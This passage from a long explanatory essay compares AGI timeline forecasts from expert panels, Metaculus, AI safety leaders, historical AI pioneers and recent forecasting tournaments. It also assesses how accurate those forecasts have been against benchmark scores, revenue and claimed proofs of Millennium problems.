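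On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, while the median answers implied a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of the gap could come from comparing a mean with medians, because a confident minority can pull up a mean more easily than a median. Some experts may also think that AI could change the world as much as farming did before most of the panel agreed to call it AGI.

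### Probabilities or predicted votes?

One of LEAP's best-known results needs to be read with more care. *Introducing LEAP*, its launch summary, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, independently develops new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks. If experts really gave that scenario a 23% chance, they would be much closer to the company leaders than their AGI dates suggest.

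A reader objected that the institute had misreported the result. The question asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match for events, and a predicted vote share isn't a probability.

The two can be far apart. Imagine an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 5% chance, moderate progress 70% and slow progress 25%. She expects panellists to disagree about what they have lived through, so that "rapid" would get 90% of the votes after rapid progress, 25% after moderate progress and 4% after slow progress. Her expected vote share for "rapid" is

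0.05 × 90% + 0.70 × 25% + 0.25 × 4% = 23%

although she thinks rapid progress itself has only a 5% chance. The vote share would equal her probability if she expected every panellist to vote for the scenario that actually happened, but people rarely agree that well.

The institute corrected its description. Experts' true probability can't be determined from this question, so it wasn't necessarily lower than 23%. The AGI question in the eighth wave also involves a panel vote, but it avoids this problem because respondents estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

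### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, combines the entries into a community prediction. Grace and colleagues report that its median year for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. The median fell by eight years in about two years, close to the pace at which the researchers' HLMI date moved between the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

Forecasts have shifted less since then. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 as the forecast date for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900 forecasters. The date for an easier milestone, "weakly general AI", was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. That was later than the date forecast in August 2025.

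A forecast can move later even in a year of fast progress, without anyone becoming more pessimistic. Each month that passes without AGI rules out some early dates and shifts their probability to later ones. In the earlier lognormal example, someone in December 2026 has a median of the end of 2034. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028 and they have learned nothing else, their median should move to late 2035. So a median that moves a few months later may reflect only the passage of time, and if it doesn't move, the forecaster has seen some evidence for shorter timelines.

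### Safety leaders and individual forecasters

People who work on the risks of advanced AI tend to expect AGI early. In February 2026, organisers surveyed attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the mean was 2034.

Selection bias is an obvious concern with *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. In the comments, titotal points out that people who worry about today's AI but don't think AGI is imminent often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to go to a summit on existential security. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 also has less reason to devote a career to it now. The survey helps show what this community believes, but its median shouldn't count as a neutral expert estimate.

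Forecasters with early medians can still give wide ranges. A reply in the same discussion quotes the January 2026 forecasts for superintelligence from two members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and 2195, and Eli Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Both men are known for warning that superintelligence could be very close, yet each gave a 10% chance that it would come after the later of his two dates or never.

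The group's views have also moved back and forth. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, whose title includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimates a 50% chance that, once AGI exists, it will take less than ten years for AI to actually do half of those jobs. His forecast is no more authoritative than anyone else's, but it is much easier to check than "two to three years". It would also be hard to write a misleading headline about it without leaving out some of his numbers.

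Researchers gave dates almost as early as the company leaders' in an October 2026 poll reported by Playtech. Of the 103 respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% said it could appear within two years, and 19.4% said three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years, or 2029 to 2031.

This poll can't show that researchers' timelines have shortened by a decade since AI Impacts' last survey. Its definition of AGI is easier to meet, its sample is less than a tenth the size, and respondents said only that AGI could appear, not that it probably would. About 52% of respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% said that it already exists or could within five years. At least 18% must have said both, so they think a breakthrough either could come within five years or has already happened.

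### How the groups compare with company leaders

| Group | Date of answers | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | 2026 | Various definitions of AGI | Mostly no probability; "already here" to 2029 |
| Researchers in the October poll | October 2026 | AI at the level of a well-trained person | 2029–2031 (middle respondent, "could appear") |
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
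| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100; about 2057 overall |

Like company leaders, safety leaders and Metaculus forecasters expect AGI soon. Their forecasts are only a few years later than Hassabis's, although many safety leaders have no commercial reason to hype the technology and some would like it to slow down. The gap is larger between people who have chosen to spend their time on AGI and broader samples of experts. The first group may know more, or they may have chosen AGI because they already thought it was near. These surveys can't distinguish the two explanations, and both are probably true to some extent.

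Some of LEAP's experts work in industry. Their forecasts should stand out if working at a company gives people secret knowledge or a strong bias, but they don't differ systematically from the other experts' forecasts. This weakens the idea that everyone inside the industry sees AGI coming while outsiders miss it. It is weaker evidence about the few people who run the leading laboratories, who have the best view of unreleased systems and also the most to gain from short timelines. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what those leaders were warning about.

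LEAP's answers also allow a rough estimate of how surprising Hassabis's date would be to the median expert. Fitting a lognormal curve to the quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065, then multiplying by 0.8, gives about a 1% chance that the panel agrees AGI exists by the end of 2029. A gamma curve gives nearly 3%. Both figures depend on extrapolating to well before the earliest date the experts gave, so neither is precise, but the chance is clearly small.

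The researchers AI Impacts surveyed considered an early date much more likely. In 2023 their pooled answers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, even though HLMI is harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI. A few very confident respondents can't fully explain this, because the median answer for when the chance would reach 10% was also just five years away. So a typical AI researcher in 2023 could consider 2047 the best single estimate and still not be very surprised by AGI in 2028. Comparing only the medians would miss this overlap with the company leaders' forecasts.

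Experts who disagree with the leaders also disagree with one another. Across all of LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts comes from disagreement between people, and about half from each person's own uncertainty. In terms of variance, a standard measure of spread,

total variance = average variance within individuals + variance between individuals

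If each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts contribute equally to the variance of the panel's combined forecast, a typical expert's forecast is about 70% as wide as the panel's, because width is proportional to the square root of variance. Most of the width would therefore remain even if all the panellists agreed on a central date.

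## How did AI predictions made before 2020 turn out?

Everyone who predicted human-level AI for a date before 2020 was wrong. This record, which sceptics have long cited against short timelines, is weaker evidence than it looks because writers often misquote the most famous predictions and the best-known study of the others contains a serious error. Forecasters also expected some narrower technologies too early and others too late.

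### The founders' predictions

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), four researchers asked for funding for ten people to work at Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. This prediction was far more modest than human-level AI in a summer, and too vague to be clearly proved wrong. Still, one of the four, John McCarthy, said in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him because "AI is harder than we thought", according to Muehlhauser (2016), a review of early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy.

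McCarthy and colleagues thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, not the machines' limited capacity. Computing power turned out to matter much more than they expected. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704, a leading computer of the late 1950s.

In a 1957 talk, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 40 years after the talk. In an email exchange the next year (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon still called the talk's predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

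Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser traces it to a 1960 essay, which makes the deadline 1980, although writers often date it to 1965. He doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in face-to-face services, some kinds of problem solving and work in rough surroundings. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) treats comparative advantage as the basis of the whole essay.

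This only partly defends Simon. Comparative advantage determines who does a job, so people can keep jobs that machines are able to do. Simon was therefore more careful about employment than his critics suggest, but his claim about what machines could do was still false in 1980.

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth four, is famous for a prediction he may not have made. The Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article, which misspelled the name of the robot it profiled, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said the robot was fit to roam the moon when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

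Minsky's own writing is a safer source. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that prediction failed in the 1990s.

I. J. Good, a mathematician and former codebreaker, came closer to a proper forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it came within a century at all. That gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for an explosion of machine-driven science, and in 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intelligence in 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved 16 years later in eight years, and his last range ended in 2004 without such a machine.

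### How typical were they?

Muehlhauser agrees that many of the field's founders were too optimistic between 1956 and about 1973, but most early AI papers gave no timeline. Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the field's methods that Muehlhauser considers largely correct.

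The earliest known survey also suggests that the famous optimists were unusual. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists (63 by AI Impacts' count) when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% 20 to 50 years, and 42% more than 50. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives the median as 50 years, or 2022, but notes that respondents probably had no option between 20 and 50. If AGI arrives in 2030, 58 years after the survey, that median will have been a respectable forecast, too early by eight years.

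The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. Investors lost money on many of them, but Muehlhauser found little sign that researchers were promising human-level AI. Counting each AI boom as another failed AGI forecast is therefore misleading.

### Is AI always 20 years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed 95 AI predictions that gave a timeline. They came from a set of 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected from the literature. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single date, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range.

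Predictions most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. In the detailed count, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put it 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones, and that recent predictions were indistinguishable from failed ones.

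There was little evidence that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions put its arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for predictions that relied on expert authority, so an AI researcher who gave an argument could count as a non-expert. Several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the results using four categories of people.

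| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

People working on AGI now expect it much sooner than other AI researchers do. But the table can't show which group is more accurate, because most of the predicted dates hadn't yet arrived.

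The sample was also small and uneven. According to the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and entries that weren't about general AI, added some missing predictions, and ended up with 65. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of those came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, so the famous study used a small part of what existed.

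AI Impacts points out a subtler problem with the comparison with failed predictions, which is that short-range predictions fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed. Ten-year predictions make up half of those failures but only a third of the total, even though people used the same three forecast lengths each time. If the failures look just like the whole set, as Armstrong and Sotala found, then older and newer predictions must differ.

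AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 placed AGI a similar number of years away, although the six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. Forecasters may have chosen a comfortable number of years and ignored the evidence. But repeating the same forecast could also be reasonable, unless they should have learned something in the meantime. Someone who gives AGI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year has a median wait of 20 years, and if it doesn't arrive this year, their median next year will still be 20 years away.

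### Radiologists and self-driving cars

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, but added that it might take ten.

Hinton was nearly right about narrow tasks. By 2020, Google researchers had reported a system that beat six radiologists at detecting breast cancer in a test on mammograms. But radiologists also have to notice unexpected problems, consult other doctors and carry out procedures. A system that works well on one hospital's images may also do worse on another's. Hospitals bought AI tools and kept hiring radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

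His advice would have done harm even if his forecast about images had been right. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if the United States had stopped taking new trainees in 2016, it would have had almost no new radiologists from 2021, when it still needed them.

Predictions about self-driving cars failed more plainly. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said over a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. Neither happened. Ford and Lyft were also wrong. Ford said in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021, and Lyft's president expected autonomous cars to provide most of the company's rides by the same year.

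Yet some cars could drive themselves by then. In October 2020, Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Expanding to other cities took years of testing, mapping and negotiation with regulators, so Waymo's slow growth was partly a delay in deployment. Tesla's cars still needed a driver ready to take over, so they lacked the capability Musk had promised.

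Slow deployment is only weak evidence against a forecast that AGI will exist in a laboratory by some date, but these cases are still relevant to forecasts of what AI will be able to do. A car that handles 99% of situations looks impressive in a video but is unsafe without a driver, and AGI may also fail in rare situations.

### Computer Go

Experts have also been too pessimistic. After Deep Blue's victory, many people thought computers would take much longer to master the board game Go than chess, because Go has far more possible moves and it is hard to tell who is winning. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a computer would beat a top professional without a handicap in maybe ten years, but added that he didn't like making predictions.

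DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. Coulom knew the existing programs as well as anyone, but extrapolating from them would not have predicted this result, because AlphaGo combined their method of searching through moves with neural networks that had learned to judge positions.

Like Simon and Minsky, Hut and Coulom aren't a representative sample of forecasters. But their mistakes show that someone who knows a field well, or has seen earlier optimists fail, can still predict a date that is much too late.

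### What a base rate can show

A *base rate* is how often something happened in similar cases, such as how often past forecasts came true. Those forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that they were often too imprecise to judge and that forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

The record justifies some correction for optimism. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, presumably because people who predict exciting dates are more likely to announce them. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts also guessed that median forecasts are about two decades earlier because optimists are more likely to become experts. Both corrections come from a time when forecasts commonly looked decades ahead, so adding 30 years to every modern date would be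 crude.

Laplace's rule of succession offers a simple starting probability. If something hasn't happened in *n* trials, and you know nothing else, the chance that it happens at least once in the next *m* trials is

m / (n + m + 1)

Someone who knew only that AGI hadn't arrived in the 70 years from 1957 to 2026, and counted each year as a failed trial, would estimate a 12% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and about 15% by the end of 2039. The median LEAP expert's forecast implied about 20% by 2039, which is surprisingly close to that estimate.

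Counting predictions instead of years gives a different answer. After the 15 failures that Armstrong and Sotala recorded, the rule gives the next prediction a 6% chance of being right whether its deadline is three years away or thirty, which can't be sensible. The 15 failures also weren't independent, because everyone who named a year before 2012 was wrong for the same reason.

More importantly, the forecasts of AGI for 1978 and 1994 are wrong whether it arrives in 2030 or 2100, so their failure doesn't help us judge whether 2030 or 2100 is more likely.

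Evidence about current systems can change a forecast. Suppose you start with a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, and you think AI would be five times as likely to look the way it does today if AGI were coming by then as it would be otherwise. Your probability should rise to about 41%. Someone who thinks today's systems are no more informative than Simon's chess programs would stay at 12%, and we can't tell from the old predictions which view is right.

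## How accurate have researchers and forecasters been since 2022?

Since 2022, researchers and forecasters have made many AI predictions with short deadlines and stated probabilities, so their accuracy is far easier to measure than Simon's or Minsky's. They have mostly underestimated AI companies' revenue and AI's scores on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test problems. On other questions, they have erred in both directions.

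### The 2022 tournament

The superforecasters' date of 2060 for "advanced AI" came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI timelines with the institute, says participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

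By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that superforecasters and AI experts gave to four outcomes that later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
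| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Unlikely events sometimes happen, so a low probability isn't always a mistake. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so a single surprise could have produced them all. In the extreme case where the least likely outcome guarantees the other three, the chance of all four is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, so the results favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. This is much closer to the truth than assuming the outcomes were independent, which would make the superforecasters' chance 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' chance about 1 in 500,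 a ratio of about 65 to 1.

Part of the experts' advantage may come from optimism about their own field. On climate technology, the specialists did worse than the superforecasters. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. If specialists usually expect fast progress in their own technology, they will be more accurate than outsiders only when progress is fast.

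Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

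This is weaker support for extrapolating AI trends than it sounds. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts of AI benchmarks.

The institute also checked whether short-run forecasting accuracy was related to views about existential risk by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. That test covered views on risk, not AGI dates, but it suggests caution about using short-run accuracy to judge long-run forecasts. AI experts in the tournament gave 2046 for advanced AI, 14 years before the superforecasters, and AI's later progress surprised them less. This does not establish that 2046 is the better date, because only nine AI experts answered that question, and a good guess about a mathematics benchmark in 2025 may reveal little about what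 happens two decades later.

### Forecasts for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, most respondents came through the website's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, which made them far more confident of early AGI than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys.

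| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Actual change as a share of forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld, original version (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
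| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% |

The median was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and too low on the other two. Epoch AI's article calls the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it used a result of 66.3%, which the group later raised to 72.6%.

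The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because errors in the earlier and later answers nearly cancelled out. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and said it had scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median answer before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median answer afterwards was about 10% too high.

Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the result, so the respondents as a group were about as uncertain as they should have been. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained the result. The benchmark figure is encouraging, but hundreds of people answering five related questions provide much less evidence than hundreds of separate questions would.

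Respondents underestimated revenue mainly because it grew so fast. The starting figure used an OpenAI number from August 2024, while Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but even threefold growth from $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

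The survey also covered OpenAI's scale for rating dangerous capabilities. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the risk level would rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that a model could meaningfully help novices with these weapons. Under the survey's rules, the risk level rose in all three categories.

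People who expected HLMI by 2030 generally predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but they weren't more accurate. On the AI research benchmarks, their forecasts scored −0.014 on average, compared with +0.059 for the others, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. The difference is far too small to be statistically significant. Nearly everyone in the survey expected HLMI by 2040, so the others' timelines were only a little longer, and the results can't show how accurate someone who expected AGI in 2060 would have been.

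### LEAP's first results

LEAP began later, when its panellists could see more of the recent progress, but they still underestimated benchmark scores.

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most panellists. AI reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents made a much better forecast more than six months earlier, with less information. They were a self-selected group with short timelines, which made their forecast more accurate on this benchmark.

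The FrontierMath scores from 2025 and 2026 are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a major update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A wrong answer key makes a correct solution count as a failure. If every error had that effect, a model could have scored at most 58% on the old version, and a score of 40.7% would mean it had solved about 70% of the sound problems. The true effect was probably smaller, but some of the apparent progress in 2026 may have come from fixing the test.

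Forecasters can also go wrong by assuming that percentages rise in a straight line. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again near 100%. It helps to convert a score *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7%, so the odds rose from 0.020 to 0.69, a factor of about 34. Another year at that rate would bring the odds to about 23, or a score of 96%, whereas a straight line would give 79%. The right curve is easy to pick in hindsight, but Todd names straight-line thinking as one of the two main reasons his early forecasts were too low. The other was that he expected progress to slow part of the way back to its pre-2024 pace.

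LEAP's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, failed even sooner. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

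Todd gives a different figure, 53% by the end of 2025. Both figures may be right, because the benchmark's problems change over time and Todd doesn't say which set he means. The sets are also small. A reader commenting on the institute's article points out that the hard set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, but together they had solved three, so the jump in the best single score exaggerates the improvement. If the 15 problems are treated as a random sample, a 95% confidence interval around GPT-5.2's score runs from about 15% to 58%. The experts' 14% was clearly too low, but with so few problems, it is uncertain by how much.

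LEAP's panellists were too cautious outside mathematics and programming as well. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. Todd reports that most panellists expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right.

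### Famous unsolved problems

AI Impacts' respondents made their biggest known error in mathematics. In December 2024, their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these seven problems, and humans had solved only one at the time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution on 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents produced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the versions the Clay institute's problem statement allows. OpenAI also released a version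 of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Mathematicians had not fully confirmed the written proof by the end of October. In a study published on 6 October, a University of Cambridge team found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution. The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it will consider a prize only after a solution has been in print for two years and is generally accepted, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

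A second result has stronger verification. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, in 17 million lines of Lean. He said he had found it working with Claude. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it, but no person has read the whole argument.

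Whether AI "solved" either problem depends on how much human help the definition allows. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved agents from one problem to another and passed useful ideas between groups. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that mathematicians and AI models had worked together. A strict reading of the forecast might require a machine to do everything alone, but even then a date in the 2050s no longer looks reasonable.

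It is harder to say how badly calibrated the researchers were. If someone gives an event the same chance each year, with a median wait of 30 years, they give it about a 5% chance (1 − 2^(−2/30)) of happening within two years. AI Impacts asks about more than 30 tasks, so even well-calibrated respondents could expect a surprise like that, and people tend to hear about the biggest miss. Still, Todd, who had been more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, gave such a result only a 7% chance by December 2027.

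### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Few forecasts overestimated the pace of progress, but *AI 2027* did. This scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI could automate AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. When the group first graded it, progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90%. At that pace, a development that the scenario predicted for two years after publication would take 27 to 34 months.

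The group is evaluating its own forecasts, and an overall pace hides large differences between individual predictions. For example, the scenario predicted that the biggest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then.

Todd also points out that the scenario showed its authors' most likely path, which was faster than their median forecast, so events can happen later than in the scenario and still earlier than in the median forecast. Accuracy so far is also weak evidence for the rest of the scenario, because its early months mostly continue existing trends, whereas its dates for superintelligence depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research.

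### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

Someone who underestimated benchmark scores should raise their forecasts of future scores. How much earlier they should expect AGI depends on what they think happens after AI masters the benchmarks.

Suppose a forecaster expected AI to master a set of benchmarks in four years and to reach AGI 20 years after that, but AI masters the benchmarks in one year. If the forecaster allowed those 20 years for unrelated problems, such as learning from experience or handling physical objects, the AGI date moves three years earlier but is still 20 years away. If the forecaster now thinks all AI research is moving four times as fast as expected, the 20 years shrink to five. The benchmark results alone don't show which conclusion is right.

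Real forecasters disagree in this way. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Erdil could expect the same benchmark scores as Lifland and still give a much later date for AGI, because he thinks those scores measure less of what matters. High scores in 2026 therefore count against long timelines that were based on slow benchmark progress, but much less against Erdil's.

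The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue is the best evidence against the second claim, since customers pay for usefulness and even the AI Digest's enthusiasts expected only half the actual figure. But $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of the world economy, and AI that could do every job would be worth far more. Revenue can therefore beat every forecast for several more years without showing that AGI is close.

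Shifting today's forecasts earlier by the size of past errors would also be a mistake, because forecasters have already seen those errors and the correction would count the same evidence twice. Todd says his predictions became more accurate after he changed his approach at the end of 2025. LEAP's superforecasters gave their AGI dates in spring 2026, when they were already much more open to early AGI than the tournament's superforecasters had been.

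A more direct test will come in 2030. Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and AI experts at 9%, although only five AI experts answered. If he does say so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which will give hardly anyone a reason to change their mind.

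## How accurate have AI companies' own predictions been?

AI company leaders have mostly expected advances to arrive sooner than they did, the opposite of other forecasters' mistake. Todd, who compared the groups in October 2026, thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic. He says it would have been fairly accurate to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

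Few of the AI company leaders' dated predictions have reached their deadlines, and the companies hold much of the evidence about those that have. Some predictions were also much more ambitious than others.

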